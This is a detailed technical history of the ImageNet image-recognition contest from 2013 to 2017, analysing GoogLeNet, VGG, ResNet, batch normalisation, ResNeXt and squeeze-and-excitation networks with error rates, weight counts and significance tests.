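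Hand-designed systems were also still improving. The best entry without a neural network, also from NUS, scored 22.39 percent, compared with 26.17 for the best one in 2012. Extending the trend of 2010 and 2011 by two years predicts between 21.0 and 22.0 percent, depending on the scale. Hand-designed systems had therefore nearly caught up with the trend that AI Impacts assumed for them, after falling well behind it in 2012. This weakens the argument that the group's estimates of AlexNet's jump, 3 to 6 years, are too low.

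### A 28 percent fall without a new principle

Clarifai's error was 28 percent lower than AlexNet's, but its method was largely the same. In his description of the entry on ImageNet's results page, Zeiler lists random patches, mirror images, dropout and an average of several networks, all of which the Toronto team had used. The network had 65 million parameters, against AlexNet's 60 million, and trained for ten days on one graphics card. The only new element he names is the visualisation technique, which is a way to choose a network's design and not part of the network itself.

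The gain came from a better individual network rather than better averaging. Clarifai's single network, at 12.54 percent, beat every other team's ensemble, and averaging several took off only another 0.8 points, compared with 1.8 for AlexNet. The public record does not fully explain why the network was better. Howard wrote that the ZFNet paper "partially detailed" Clarifai's system, but the best single network in that paper was 3.6 points worse on the same photographs. Zeiler may have used an important technique that he did not publish.

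The winning error would have fallen in 2013 even without Clarifai. NUS would have won with 12.95 percent, 21 percent lower than AlexNet's error, and the next three teams were within 1.3 points of NUS. In 2012, only the Toronto team had beaten the previous year's winning error.

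## 2014: GoogLeNet and VGG, two routes to deeper networks

GoogLeNet, a 22-layer network from a team at Google, won the 2014 contest with an error of 6.66 percent, down from Clarifai's 11.74 percent the year before. VGG, from Oxford's Visual Geometry Group, came second with 7.32 percent, using networks of up to 19 layers. Both were much deeper than AlexNet, which had eight layers. The two teams worked independently and found different ways to add layers without making the network too large or too slow to train.

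The fall of 5.1 points was 43 percent of the previous error, a larger share than AlexNet's 36 percent in 2012. It took less than ten months, because the 2013 results had not come out until November. Russakovsky and colleagues write that the error "almost halved" as the contest grew from 24 teams to 36, with 123 entries across all tasks. In *Building a deeper understanding of images*, Szegedy, a member of the winning team, claimed to have doubled the quality of the 2013 results, but halving Clarifai's error would have required a score of 5.87 percent.

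| Team | What it averaged | Top-5 error (%) | 99.9 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | Seven 22-layer networks | 6.66 | 6.40 to 6.92 |
| VGG | Seven networks of 16 or 19 layers | 7.32 | 7.05 to 7.60 |
| MSRA (Microsoft Research) | Several networks that accept images of any size | 8.06 | 7.78 to 8.34 |
| Andrew Howard | Enlarged versions of ZFNet | 8.11 | 7.83 to 8.39 |
| DeeperVision | Networks of ten or more layers | 9.51 | 9.21 to 9.82 |

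First and second place differed by 669 misclassified photographs, and their confidence intervals do not overlap. MSRA and Howard differed by only 51, which chance could easily explain.

### VGG: one small filter size throughout

Simonyan and Zisserman (2014), in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, measured the effect of depth by adding convolutional layers while keeping the rest of the design fixed. Nearly all of these layers used filters of 3 by 3 pixels, the smallest size that has a centre as well as a left, right, top and bottom.

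Stacked layers of small filters can cover a large area. A neuron in the first layer responds to a patch of 3 by 3 pixels. A neuron in the second layer responds to a 3 by 3 block of first-layer outputs, which together cover 5 by 5 pixels. A third layer extends this to 7 by 7, the size of the first-layer filters in ZFNet.

The stack also needs fewer weights. Suppose that each layer receives $C$ channels (a channel is the grid of outputs from one filter) and produces $C$ channels. Each 3 by 3 filter then has $3^2C$ weights, and a layer has $C$ filters. Three such layers have

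$$3 \times 3^2C^2 = 27C^2$$

weights, while one layer of 7 by 7 filters has $7^2C^2 = 49C^2$, or 81 percent more. With 256 channels, that is 1.8 million weights for the stack and 3.2 million for the single layer. The stack also applies the rectified unit three times instead of once, so it can represent more complicated patterns. Simonyan and Zisserman checked this by replacing each pair of 3 by 3 layers in a 13-layer network with one layer of 5 by 5 filters, which covers the same area. The top-1 error was 7 percent higher.

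The 81 percent is a comparison with a hypothetical network that uses large filters. The actual VGG networks were large, with 133 to 144 million weights, more than twice as many as AlexNet. Most of these are in the first fully connected layer, which has about 103 million weights connecting 7 × 7 × 512 inputs to 4,096 neurons. The extra convolutional layers added few weights by comparison.

| Learned layers | Weights (millions) | Error, one training size (%) | Error, random training sizes (%) |
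|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 133 | 10.4 | not reported |
| 13 | 133 | 9.9 | not reported |
| 16, three of them with 1 by 1 filters | 134 | 9.4 | 8.8 |
| 16 | 138 | 8.8 | 8.1 |
| 19 | 144 | 9.0 | 8.0 |

These are top-5 errors of single networks on the validation set. Going from 11 layers to 16 cut the error by 1.6 points, but going from 16 to 19 made almost no difference. Simonyan and Zisserman concluded that adding layers stopped helping at 19 on this dataset, though they thought deeper networks might help on larger ones.

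Deep networks were also hard to start training, because badly chosen initial weights can make the training signal unstable as it passes back through many layers, and learning can stall. The Oxford team therefore trained the 11-layer network first and copied seven of its layers into the deeper networks. They later found that a better way of choosing random weights made this step unnecessary. Training one network took two to three weeks on four graphics cards.

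Damping neurons whose neighbours were very active had helped AlexNet but proved unnecessary in VGG, where it raised the error of the 11-layer network from 10.4 to 10.5 percent.

### GoogLeNet: several filter sizes side by side

The Google team wanted a network that needed little enough computation to be used outside a laboratory. In *Going deeper with convolutions*, Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014) describe a limit of 1.5 billion multiplications (each with an addition) for one pass through the network. They built the network from a block called the Inception module, named partly after the internet meme "we need to go deeper".

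An ordinary convolutional layer has filters of one size. An Inception module applies 1 by 1, 3 by 3 and 5 by 5 filters to the same input, along with max-pooling, and joins the outputs. The next module can then use both fine detail and broader patterns. GoogLeNet has nine of these modules stacked on a few ordinary layers.

In this simple form the module would need far too much computation. Each 5 by 5 filter needs 25 weights for every input channel, and the pooling branch passes on as many channels as it receives, so the output would gain channels with every module. The team therefore put 1 by 1 filters before the larger filters and after the pooling. A 1 by 1 filter computes a weighted sum of the channels at a single position, so 16 such filters turn any number of channels into 16. The idea came from "Network in network", a design by the Singapore team that had finished second in 2013.

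The first module shows how much this saves. It receives 192 channels on a 28 × 28 grid and applies 32 filters of size 5 × 5.

- Applied directly, the filters need 5 × 5 × 192 × 32 = 153,600 weights. Using each weight at all 784 positions takes about 120 million multiplications.
- With 16 filters of 1 by 1 in front, the two steps need 192 × 16 = 3,072 and 5 × 5 × 16 × 32 = 12,800 weights. Together they take about 12 million multiplications, a tenth as many.

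The other large reduction in weights comes at the end of the network. GoogLeNet averages each of its last 1,024 channels over the whole grid and passes the averages to a single layer of about a million weights. AlexNet's first fully connected layer alone had about 38 million. Switching to averaging also raised top-1 accuracy by about 0.6 points.

Szegedy and colleagues claim that GoogLeNet has 12 times fewer parameters than AlexNet, but the figures in their layer-by-layer table add up to about 7 million parameters, which is closer to nine times fewer. VGG's 16-layer network has about 20 times as many parameters as GoogLeNet. By the same method of counting, it needs about 15 billion multiplications for one 224-pixel patch, ten times as many as GoogLeNet.

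To help the training signal reach the early layers, the team attached two small extra classifiers partway up the network. They added 0.3 times each classifier's error to the main error during training, then removed both classifiers before testing.

It is less clear why the module works so well. Its design began as an attempt to use dense blocks, which computers process quickly, to approximate a theoretical result about sparse networks, in which each neuron connects to only a few others. The team writes that it is "still questionable whether its quality can be attributed to the guiding principles" behind the design. The team had also kept changing how it sampled training images in the months before the contest, and could not identify the best way to train the network. The paper has no controlled comparison with a plain network that uses the same amount of computation, so the share of the improvement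 that came from the module is unknown.

### How much averaging contributed

GoogLeNet's winning score came from 1,008 predictions for each photograph. The team resized the photograph to four sizes and took three overlapping squares from each. From each square it took six crops (the four corners, the centre and the whole square shrunk to the same size) and their mirror images. That makes 4 × 3 × 6 × 2 = 144 crops, and each of the seven networks classified all of them. At 1.5 billion multiplications per prediction, labelling one photograph took about 1.5 trillion.

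The team measured the benefit on the validation set, where the full system scored 6.67 percent, almost exactly its official score.

| Top-5 error (%) | 1 crop | 10 crops | 144 crops |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 10.07 | 9.15 | 7.89 |
| Seven networks | 8.09 | 7.62 | 6.67 |

Averaging over both crops and networks removed 3.40 points (the paper misprints this as 3.45), or about a third of the error of one network with one crop. Using more crops alone removed 2.18 points, and using more networks alone removed 1.98. These add up to more than 3.40 because the two kinds of averaging correct some of the same mistakes.

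GoogLeNet needed both seven networks and 144 crops per photograph to win. Seven networks with only ten crops had an error of 7.62 percent, and one network with all 144 crops had an error of 7.89 percent. Either result would have put it behind VGG. Szegedy and colleagues consider so many crops unnecessary in practice, since each further crop adds little. But going from 10 to 144 crops cut the single network's error by another 1.26 points, more than going from 1 to 10 had.

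Six of the seven networks had the same design, and all seven started from the same initial weights, which the team attributes mainly to an oversight. Apart from the seventh's design, the networks differed only in how their training images were sampled and ordered. Averaging networks with more varied designs might have helped more, but the team did not test this.

Averaging does not explain most of the progress since 2013, however. One GoogLeNet network with one crop already had a lower error than Clarifai's whole ensemble. Clarifai's best single network had an error of 12.54 percent. A single GoogLeNet had an error of 9.15 percent with ten crops, as in AlexNet, and 7.89 percent with 144. The individual network had therefore improved by between 3.4 and 4.7 points, depending on which number of crops makes the fairer comparison.

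### VGG's better score after the contest

The Oxford team had not finished its best networks by the deadline. Six of the seven networks in its entry had been trained on images of a single size. Afterwards the team fully trained networks on images of random sizes, with the shorter side between 256 and 512 pixels, to expose them to objects at many scales. Two of these networks together had a top-5 error of 7.0 percent on the test set, which fell to 6.8 percent when the team also averaged over 150 crops. The lower figure is inside the 99.9 percent interval for GoogLeNet's winning score, so the clear gap between the two designs in the contest had practically disappeared.

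Training on randomly resized images, testing at three image sizes and using extra crops together lowered the 16-layer network's validation error from 8.8 to 7.2 percent. This 1.6-point improvement equalled the gain from increasing the depth from 11 to 16 layers.

Simonyan and Zisserman also report that a single VGG network beats a single GoogLeNet network by 0.9 points, with a top-5 error of 7.0 percent against 7.9. VGG's figure is from the test set and GoogLeNet's is from the validation set, where the gap is 0.8 points. VGG's lead also depends on training done after the contest. In the contest itself, according to ImageNet, VGG's single network had an error of 8.43 percent, worse than GoogLeNet's 7.89.

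The Oxford team published its two best VGG networks, and other researchers soon used them for tasks such as finding objects and describing pictures. *A Survey of the Recent Architectures of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) attributes VGG's fame, despite its second place, to its simplicity, uniform layout and depth. The GoogLeNet paper won a 2025 Longuet-Higgins Prize, which the IEEE Computer Society (2025) describes as a "test of time" award for computer vision papers from a decade earlier.

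### The fall without the two deepest entries

If neither GoogLeNet nor VGG had entered, MSRA would have won with 8.06 percent, 31 percent below Clarifai's error. About 3.7 points of the year's 5.1-point drop therefore did not depend on those two designs. MSRA's main addition was a pooling layer that produces a fixed-length output from an image of any size, so the network could process whole photographs at several scales. The team reported that the layer improved networks of various depths.

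Howard, again working alone, came within a fraction of a point of MSRA. He enlarged ZFNet to seven convolutional layers and trained it for more than six weeks on one graphics card. He then retrained copies on larger and smaller versions of the images, which took about a third as long as training from scratch. This gave an error of 8.92 percent. Two corrections borrowed from the Singapore team's 2013 entry reduced it to 8.11 percent.

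More layers did not guarantee a lower error. A team from Singapore and Samsung used networks with 14 learned layers and had a top-5 error of 9.79 percent, well behind Howard.

In 2014, 9 of the 22 teams on ImageNet's list of entries trained on provided data had a lower error than Clarifai's winning entry from 2013.

### Solved and unsolved categories

The 6.66 percent error is an average, and results differed widely between categories. For each category, Russakovsky and colleagues took the best accuracy achieved by any entry from 2012 to 2014, including entries that used outside data. In 121 of the 1,000 categories, at least one entry had labelled every test photograph correctly. In the hardest category, the best accuracy was 59 percent.

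The organisers rightly call this measure "optimistic". With only about 100 test photographs per category, choosing the best of many entries after seeing the results favours lucky ones. Even so, combining the best result in every category gave an error of 5.4 percent, less than 1.3 points better than GoogLeNet and slightly worse than the trained annotator's 5.1 percent.

The categories with perfect accuracy included the red fox and the stingray. The hardest included hooks and water bottles, which are shiny or transparent; velvet, which is a material rather than an object; and restaurants, which look very different from one another. Average accuracy was 97.0 percent for natural objects and 92.8 percent for man-made ones, so the error on man-made objects was more than twice as high.

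An object's size in the picture correlated only weakly with accuracy (0.14). Real-world size mattered more. After matching the groups for how much of the picture the objects filled, the organisers found accuracy of 97.0 percent for large things such as lions and schooners, and under 94 percent for medium and small ones. Very large things such as mosques and steel arch bridges reached 96.4 percent, but entries often failed to draw an accurate box around them. The organisers concluded that the networks were probably recognising many of these from their distinctive backgrounds.

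## 2015: ResNet and the largest proportional fall

In 2015 the winning error fell from 6.66 to 3.57 percent. This drop of 3.1 points, or 46 percent, was the largest proportional drop in any year of the contest. The winners, four researchers at Microsoft Research who entered as MSRA, used residual networks, or ResNets, with up to 152 layers. A Google team with a different design missed only 14 more photographs out of 100,000.

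The longer gap between contests accounts for some of the 46 percent fall, since it was about fourteen months instead of less than ten. The error fell by about 5.7 percent per month between the 2013 and 2014 contests, and by about 4.4 percent per month between the 2014 and 2015 contests.

### Two results between contests

More than half of the year's fall came months before the contest. In February 2015, *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) reported an error of 4.94 percent. The same four Microsoft researchers later won the contest. They had let the network learn part of the shape of its rectified units and had found a better way to choose the initial weights. Later that month, *Batch Normalization* (Ioffe and Szegedy, 2015) reported 4.82 percent for a Google network that rescaled the values inside each layer during training. The contest's own server scored both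 networks on the 100,000 test photographs, so their results can go on the same curve as the winning errors. Google's result accounts for 1.84 of the 3.09 points between GoogLeNet and MSRA's winning entry. Both results were slightly below the 5.1 percent that one trained person had scored.

### Getting deep networks to start learning

The new initial weights and the rescaling both addressed a problem that the Oxford team had met with VGG in 2014, when its deeper networks would not start learning from random weights. The Microsoft team worked out why. Suppose each neuron in layer $l$ has $n_l$ inputs and random initial weights $w_l$. The rectified units turn about half of the incoming values into zero, so the spread (variance) of the layer's outputs $y_l$ is

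$$\text{Var}[y_l] = \tfrac{1}{2}\, n_l\, \text{Var}[w_l]\, \text{Var}[y_{l-1}]$$

The variance of the signal stays the same from layer to layer only if the weights have a variance of $2/n_l$. An older rule used $1/n_l$, which halves the variance of the signal at every layer, so after 30 layers typical values are about 33,000 times too small. In the team's tests, a 22-layer network learned under either rule, but a 30-layer network learned only under the new one.

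The learned rectifier, though named in the paper's title, reduced the error less than adding filters did. The new unit multiplies negative inputs by a number that the network learns along with its weights, instead of setting them to zero. In a 19-layer network, this reduced the top-5 error on the validation set from 6.51 to 6.28 percent. Using more filters in each layer of a 22-layer network reduced it from 6.27 to 5.71 percent, and averaging six networks brought the test error to 4.94 percent. Compared with the team's own entry in the 2014 contest, the error fell in 824 of the 1,000 categories and rose in 49.

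Google's method, batch normalisation, deals with a problem that continues throughout training. Whenever the program adjusts an early layer, the later layers receive different values and have to readjust. Batch normalisation takes the values $x$ of one channel across the current batch of photographs, subtracts their mean $\mu$ and divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$\hat{x} = \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma}, \qquad y = \gamma \hat{x} + \beta$$

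The network learns $\gamma$ and $\beta$, so it can restore the original scale if that works better.

The main benefit of batch normalisation was faster training. An Inception network (the family that includes GoogLeNet) needed 31 million training steps to reach 72.2 percent top-1 accuracy without it and 13.3 million with it. It also allowed larger adjustments to the weights at each step. With adjustments five times larger and several other changes to training, the network needed only 2.1 million steps. Without batch normalisation, adjustments of that size made the weights grow until the computer could no longer represent them. A version with even larger adjustments reached 74.8 percent accuracy, and six networks based on it produced the 4.82 percent error.

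### More layers, higher training error

Very deep networks could now learn, but they did worse than shallower ones. The Microsoft team's 30-layer network had a top-5 error of 16.59 percent, compared with 13.34 percent for a similar 14-layer network. In February the team therefore made its best network wider instead of deeper.

By December the same researchers had a remedy, which they described in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015). They first reproduced the problem with "plain" networks, simple stacks of layers in the style of VGG. They then added connections that carry each block's input around its layers, and compared the two kinds of network at the same depth.

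| Learned layers | Plain network, top-1 error (%) | Residual network, top-1 error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 27.94 | 27.88 |
| 34 | 28.54 | 25.03 |

Going from 18 to 34 layers raised the plain network's error on the validation set, averaged over ten crops, by 0.6 percentage points and lowered the residual network's by 2.85.

Throughout training, the 34-layer plain network had a higher error than the 18-layer one even on the training images, so overfitting does not explain its worse result.

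This is odd, because the deeper network can represent everything that the shallower one can. Adding 16 layers that pass their input on unchanged to a trained 18-layer network would give a 34-layer network with exactly the same error. A 34-layer solution that matches the shallower network therefore exists, but training fails to find it.

Kaiming He and colleagues also doubted that the training signal was fading on its way back through the layers, because their plain networks used batch normalisation and the signals they measured had a healthy size. Training for three times as long did not help. They suspected that deep plain networks learn extremely slowly, but left the cause for later work.

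### Learning a correction to the input

If training has trouble finding layers that leave their input alone, the network can be built so that doing nothing is easy. Call the input to a small group of layers $x$ and the ideal output $H(x)$. In a plain network the layers must produce the whole of $H(x)$. In a residual network they produce only the difference, $F(x) = H(x) - x$, and a shortcut connection adds the input back:

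$$y = F(x) + x$$

If an input value is 5 and the ideal output is 5.2, the layers need to add only 0.2. If the ideal output is the input itself, training can push the weights towards zero. A plain group of layers would need a particular set of weights to reproduce its input, and the rectified units between the layers make that harder because they discard negative values.

In the 34-layer network, $F$ consists of two convolutional layers with a rectified unit between them, and another rectified unit follows the addition. The shortcut has no weights and needs almost no computation. The plain and residual networks in the table therefore have the same number of weights at each depth, and the 3.5-point gap at 34 layers comes from the shortcuts alone. The shortcuts lowered the 34-layer network's top-5 error from 10.02 to 7.76 percent. At 18 layers they barely changed the final error, although the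 residual network learned faster at the start.

The addition works only if $x$ and $F(x)$ have the same number of channels, but the number doubles at a few points in the network. Filling the missing channels with zeros gave the 7.76 percent, and using a small set of learned weights to convert $x$ to the right size gave 7.46. Putting learned weights on every shortcut gave 7.40. These differences are small compared with the gap to the plain network, so most of the improvement came from the simple addition.

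The team designed the network on the assumption that the useful corrections are small. To check this, they measured the outputs of individual layers in networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images. The outputs were generally smaller in residual networks than in plain ones, and smaller still in deeper residual networks. This fits the idea that each layer changes its input slightly, but it doesn't show why plain networks fail to learn the same thing.

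### From 34 to 152 layers

For the deeper networks, the team needed a block that took less computation, and designed one with three layers instead of two. In the early part of the network, 1 by 1 filters reduce 256 channels to 64, 3 by 3 filters process those 64, and more 1 by 1 filters restore the 256. This block has 16,384 + 36,864 + 16,384 = 69,632 weights, while two layers of 3 by 3 filters working directly on 256 channels would have about 1.18 million. The 152-layer network consists of 50 three-layer blocks, plus one convolutional layer at the start and one fully connected layer at the end.

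| Learned layers | Multiplications per crop (billions) | Top-5 error, ten crops (%) | Top-5 error, whole image at several sizes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | 3.6 | 7.46 | 5.71 |
| 50 | 3.8 | 6.71 | 5.25 |
| 101 | 7.6 | 6.05 | 4.60 |
| 152 | 11.3 | 5.71 | 4.49 |

These are all single networks scored on the validation set. The 152-layer network needs less computation than the 16-layer VGG, which takes 15.3 billion multiplications. It had an error of 4.49 percent, lower than any earlier ensemble's, including the two from February, although their scores come from the test set. GoogLeNet's best single-network error had been 7.89 percent, so most of the progress since 2014 came from better individual networks rather than more averaging.

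The benefit of extra layers shrank quickly. In the last column, going from 50 to 101 layers lowered the error by 0.65 points, and going from 101 to 152 lowered it by 0.11 while using almost 50% more computation. The step from 34 to 50 layers is harder to interpret because the type of block also changed.

The team also tested residual networks with up to 1,202 layers on CIFAR-10. The 110-layer network had a test error of 6.43 percent, and the 1,202-layer network had 7.93 percent. The shortcuts had removed the training problem, and the larger network's training error was below 0.1 percent, so its higher test error was probably due to overfitting, with the network too big for the dataset.

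MSRA's contest entry averaged six residual networks of different depths. Only two of them had 152 layers, because the team had no more ready by the deadline.

### First and second place were practically tied

ImageNet ranks the 2015 entries as follows. The intervals are calculated from the scores with the formula below the table.

| Team | Top-5 error (%) | Photographs missed | 99.9 percent interval |
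|---|---|---|---|
| MSRA (Microsoft) | 3.567 | 3,567 | 3.37 to 3.76 |
| ReCeption (Google) | 3.581 | 3,581 | 3.39 to 3.77 |
| Trimps-Soushen | 4.581 | 4,581 | 4.36 to 4.80 |
| Qualcomm Research | 4.873 | 4,873 | 4.65 to 5.10 |

A different random sample of 100,000 photographs would have given each team a slightly different score. For an error rate $p$ on $N$ photographs, the typical size of that variation (the standard error) is

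$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.0357 \times 0.9643}{100{,}000}} \approx 0.00059$$

This is 0.059 percentage points, or 59 photographs. MSRA's lead over Google was 14.

That comparison is a little unfair to MSRA, because both teams labelled the same photographs. A sample with many hard photographs would worsen both scores and might not change the gap. A stricter test counts only the photographs that exactly one of the two systems got right. If there are $m$ of them and the systems are equally good, chance typically produces a gap of about $\sqrt{m}$. A lead of 14 is significant at the usual 5 percent level only if $m$ is at most 51. Each system missed more than 3,500 photographs, so their mistakes would have to be almost identical for $m$ to be that small.

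ImageNet's page doesn't give $m$, but it must be far larger than 51. MSRA also entered another mixture of its own networks, which scored 3.690 percent. That mixture made 123 more errors than MSRA's winning entry, so the two disagreed on at least 123 photographs. Systems from two companies with different designs almost certainly disagreed on more. Averaging a different set of residual networks changed MSRA's error count by about nine times the gap between first and second place.

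If Microsoft had not entered, the winning error would have been 3.581 percent, still a 46 percent fall from 2014. Without Google as well, Trimps-Soushen would have won with 4.581 percent, a fall of 31 percent. Trimps-Soushen got exactly 1,000 more photographs wrong than Google, a difference far too large to be due to chance. Nine of the 23 teams that used only provided data had a lower error than GoogLeNet, the 2014 winner. The best entry with outside data had an error of 4.354 percent, well behind Microsoft and Google.

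Microsoft's lead was much clearer in the contest's other tasks. When programs also had to draw a box around the object, Microsoft's error was 9.0 percent, against 12.3 for Trimps-Soushen and 19.6 for Google. In the detection task, Microsoft had the best result in 194 of 200 categories. This may be part of why ResNet is so much better known than the Google design that matched it at naming objects.

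### Google's route to the same score

ImageNet's page describes ReCeption only as an average of four networks from the "next generation" of Inception. It was almost certainly a version of the network now called Inception-v3, which *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (Szegedy, Vanhoucke and colleagues, 2015) described that December.

Inception-v3 reduces computation by splitting large filters into smaller ones. Like VGG, it uses pairs of 3 by 3 layers in place of 5 by 5 ones. In the middle of the network, a 1 by 7 filter followed by a 7 by 1 filter covers the same area as a 7 by 7 filter but uses 14 weights instead of 49. The team used the saved computation to make the network bigger. It has 42 layers and fewer than 25 million weights, and needs about 5 billion multiplications per crop, less than half as many as the 152-layer ResNet.

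The same paper corrects part of the account of GoogLeNet. In new experiments, extra classifiers like GoogLeNet's made no difference early in training, where the team had expected a benefit, but helped slightly near the end. Removing the lower classifier did no harm. The team now thinks the extra classifiers reduce overfitting.

Szegedy, Ioffe and colleagues at Google then compared Inception networks with and without residual connections, using roughly equal computation, in *Inception-v4, Inception-ResNet and the Impact of Residual Connections on Learning* (2016). The table shows results for single networks on the validation set, with 12 crops per image.

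| Size | Without residual connections: top-5 error (%) | With residual connections: top-5 error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller pair | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Larger pair | 4.2 | 4.1 |

The residual versions of Inception trained much faster but reached practically the same error, and network size affected the error more than residual connections did. The Google team concluded that residual connections are not necessary for training very deep networks, "at least for image recognition", though it allowed that this might not hold for still deeper networks. Averaging one Inception-v4 network and three residual ones gave a test error of 3.08 percent, half a percentage point below the 2015 winning error.

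Google's result conflicts more with Microsoft's interpretation than with its measurements. Microsoft's experiments show that shortcuts lower the error of a plain 34-layer stack. Google's networks instead had several parallel branches in each module, and they were much shallower than 152 layers. Shortcuts were a good way to reach an error of about 3.6 percent in 2015, but Google's result shows that they were not the only way.

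Batch normalisation is a stronger candidate for the main idea behind the year's fall. Microsoft applied it after every convolution in its residual networks, and Google had used it in its Inception networks since February. Qualcomm, in fourth place, also used it in an Inception-style design. No team published a version of its 2015 entry without batch normalisation, so how much of the fall it caused is unknown.

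## 2016 and 2017: Trimps-Soushen, SENet and the last contest

The winning error fell from 3.57 to 2.99 percent in 2016 and to 2.25 percent in 2017, the last year of the contest. The 2016 winner, Trimps-Soushen, combined several kinds of network that other groups had designed. The 2017 winner, WMW, added a small new component, the squeeze-and-excitation block, to existing designs. Most of the leading systems in both years used the residual connections that Microsoft had introduced in 2015.

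### 2016: a winner without a new design

Trimps-Soushen came from a research institute of China's Ministry of Public Security. On ImageNet's results page, the team lists four families of network: Inception, Inception-ResNet, ResNet and Wide ResNet (a residual network with more channels per layer). It combined the networks' predictions, giving more weight to the more accurate networks. Its talk at the contest workshop, "Good practices for deep feature fusion" (ImageNet, 2016), was also about combining networks.

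The weighting itself probably contributed little. If $a_k$ is the accuracy of network $k$ and $p_k$ its predicted probabilities, a weighted average is

$$p = \frac{\sum_k a_k\, p_k}{\sum_k a_k}$$

Good networks in 2016 all had top-5 accuracies of around 95 percent. If the team weighted its networks directly by accuracy, two networks at 95.5 and 94 percent would get weights of 0.504 and 0.496, almost the same as in a simple average. In that case, the quality and variety of the networks must have mattered more than the weighting.

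| Team | What it used | Top-5 error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Trimps-Soushen | Networks from four existing families | 2.991 |
| ResNeXt | 101-layer residual networks with parallel paths | 3.031 |
| CU-DeepLink | More than 20 networks, most with over 500 layers | 3.042 |
| SamExynos | Three networks | 3.171 |
| SamExynos | One network ("single model") | 3.614 |

The ResNeXt team, from the University of California San Diego and Facebook, included Kaiming He, who had led the work on ResNet. ResNeXt splits the middle of each residual block into parallel paths of the same shape. In one version, the block first reduces 256 channels to 128 and divides these into 32 groups of four. Each 3 by 3 filter uses only the four channels in its group, so this layer needs 32 × (3 × 3 × 4 × 4) = 4,608 weights. With the 1 by 1 filters before and after it, the block has 70,144 weights. The corresponding ResNet block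 has almost as many, 69,632, but half as many channels in its middle layer.

Hu, Shen and colleagues trained ResNet and ResNeXt by the same procedure for *Squeeze-and-Excitation Networks* (2017), their paper on the 2017 winner. On the validation set, with one crop per image, the 50-layer ResNet had a top-5 error of 7.48 percent and the 50-layer ResNeXt had 5.90 percent. ResNeXt used about 10 percent more computation.

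CU-DeepLink, from the Chinese University of Hong Kong and the company SenseTime, combined several Inception modules into larger ones and stacked these into very deep networks. The networks began to overfit late in training, so the team used stochastic depth, which skips randomly chosen blocks at each training step. Its best network had an error of 4.27 percent on the validation set with one crop. The team also trained a small neural network to combine the large networks' predictions. Its best entry using this method missed only seven fewer test photographs than its basic ensemble, and an ensemble that weighted the networks differently for each category missed 47 more.

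Trimps-Soushen's lead over ResNeXt was only 40 photographs. By the test used for the 2015 result, that lead is significant at the 5 percent level only if there were at most 416 photographs that one system got right and the other got wrong. Each system missed about 3,000, so they would have to share about 93 percent of their mistakes. No one has published the overlap, but one that high would be surprising for such different ensembles. Tuning one of ResNeXt's ensembles on the validation images reduced its test errors by 93, more than twice the gap between first and second place.

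The winning error would have fallen almost as much in 2016 without Trimps-Soushen. ResNeXt alone would have lowered it by 15 percent, compared with the actual 16, and 10 of the 14 teams that trained on the provided data beat Microsoft's 2015 score. Trimps-Soushen's own error fell much more, by 35 percent, from 4.58 percent in 2015 to 2.99 percent.

Individual networks were also still improving. The best entry described as a single model, from Samsung's SamExynos team, had an error of 3.614 percent. It got only 47 more photographs wrong than the six networks that had won for Microsoft a year earlier, though it used many crops of each photograph, at eight sizes. On the validation set its error was 3.56 percent, 21 percent lower than the 4.49 percent of Microsoft's best single network, which was also tested on each photograph at several sizes. The winning error fell less, proportionally, over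 the same year.

A team from Northeastern University tried dividing the task instead. It trained one 200-layer network on the 417 categories of living things and another on the remaining 583, most of them man-made objects. Using one crop of each image, the first network had a validation error of 3.17 percent and the second 7.87 percent. This matches the organisers' finding from earlier contests that man-made objects were harder. The team could not find a good way to combine the two networks, and its combined entry had a test error of 7.29 percent, compared with 3.98 percent for its ordinary ensemble.

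### The squeeze-and-excitation block

WMW consisted of Jie Hu and Gang Sun of Momenta, a Chinese self-driving technology company, and Li Shen of the University of Oxford. Their networks, called SENets, contain squeeze-and-excitation (SE) blocks, which use information from the whole photograph to keep some channels strong and weaken others. In an ordinary convolutional layer, each filter responds to a small patch, and its weights are the same for every photograph.

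Suppose a layer has produced 256 channels, each a grid of 56 by 56 values. The block works in three steps.

1. It averages each channel over its whole grid (the squeeze). The 3,136 values in each channel become one number, so the block now has a list of 256 averages.
2. It passes the averages through two small fully connected layers (the excitation). The first reduces the 256 numbers to 16 and applies rectified units. The second expands the 16 back to 256, and a function called the sigmoid turns each result into a multiplier between 0 and 1.
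3. It multiplies every value in a channel by that channel's multiplier.

In symbols, let $u_c(i,j)$ be the value of channel $c$ at position $(i,j)$ on a grid of height $H$ and width $W$. Let $W_1$ and $W_2$ be the weights of the two small layers and $\sigma$ the sigmoid. Then

$$z_c = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i,j} u_c(i,j), \qquad s = \sigma\big(W_2 \max(0,\, W_1 z)\big), \qquad \tilde{x}_c = s_c\, u_c$$

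Suppose, for example, that the averages suggest much of the picture is water. The block could then multiply a channel that responds to fins by 0.9 and one that responds to wheels by 0.1. For a street scene, it could do the reverse. The multipliers do not have to add up to one, so the block can keep many channels strong at once. In a residual network, the block rescales only the correction $F(x)$, before the shortcut adds the input back.

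The block needs little computation because its small layers run once per photograph, not at every position. In the example they have 2 × 256 × 16 = 8,192 weights, and rescaling the channels takes another 0.8 million multiplications. The filters in the corresponding block of a 50-layer ResNet take about 218 million multiplications. Adding SE blocks throughout that network raised its total computation by 0.26 percent, from 3.86 to 3.87 billion multiplications, and added about 2.5 million weights, or 10 percent. Running time grew more than computation did, with a training step on eight graphics cards taking 209 milliseconds instead of 190.

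### How much the block helped

Hu and colleagues added SE blocks to eight network designs and trained each design with and without them. They measured the top-5 error of single networks on the validation set, with one crop per image.

| Network | Without SE blocks (%) | With SE blocks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| VGG, 16 layers | 8.81 | 7.70 |
| Inception with batch normalisation | 7.89 | 7.14 |
| ResNet, 50 layers | 7.48 | 6.62 |
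| ResNet, 101 layers | 6.52 | 6.07 |
| ResNet, 152 layers | 6.34 | 5.73 |
| ResNeXt, 50 layers | 5.90 | 5.49 |
| ResNeXt, 101 layers | 5.57 | 5.01 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 5.21 | 4.79 |

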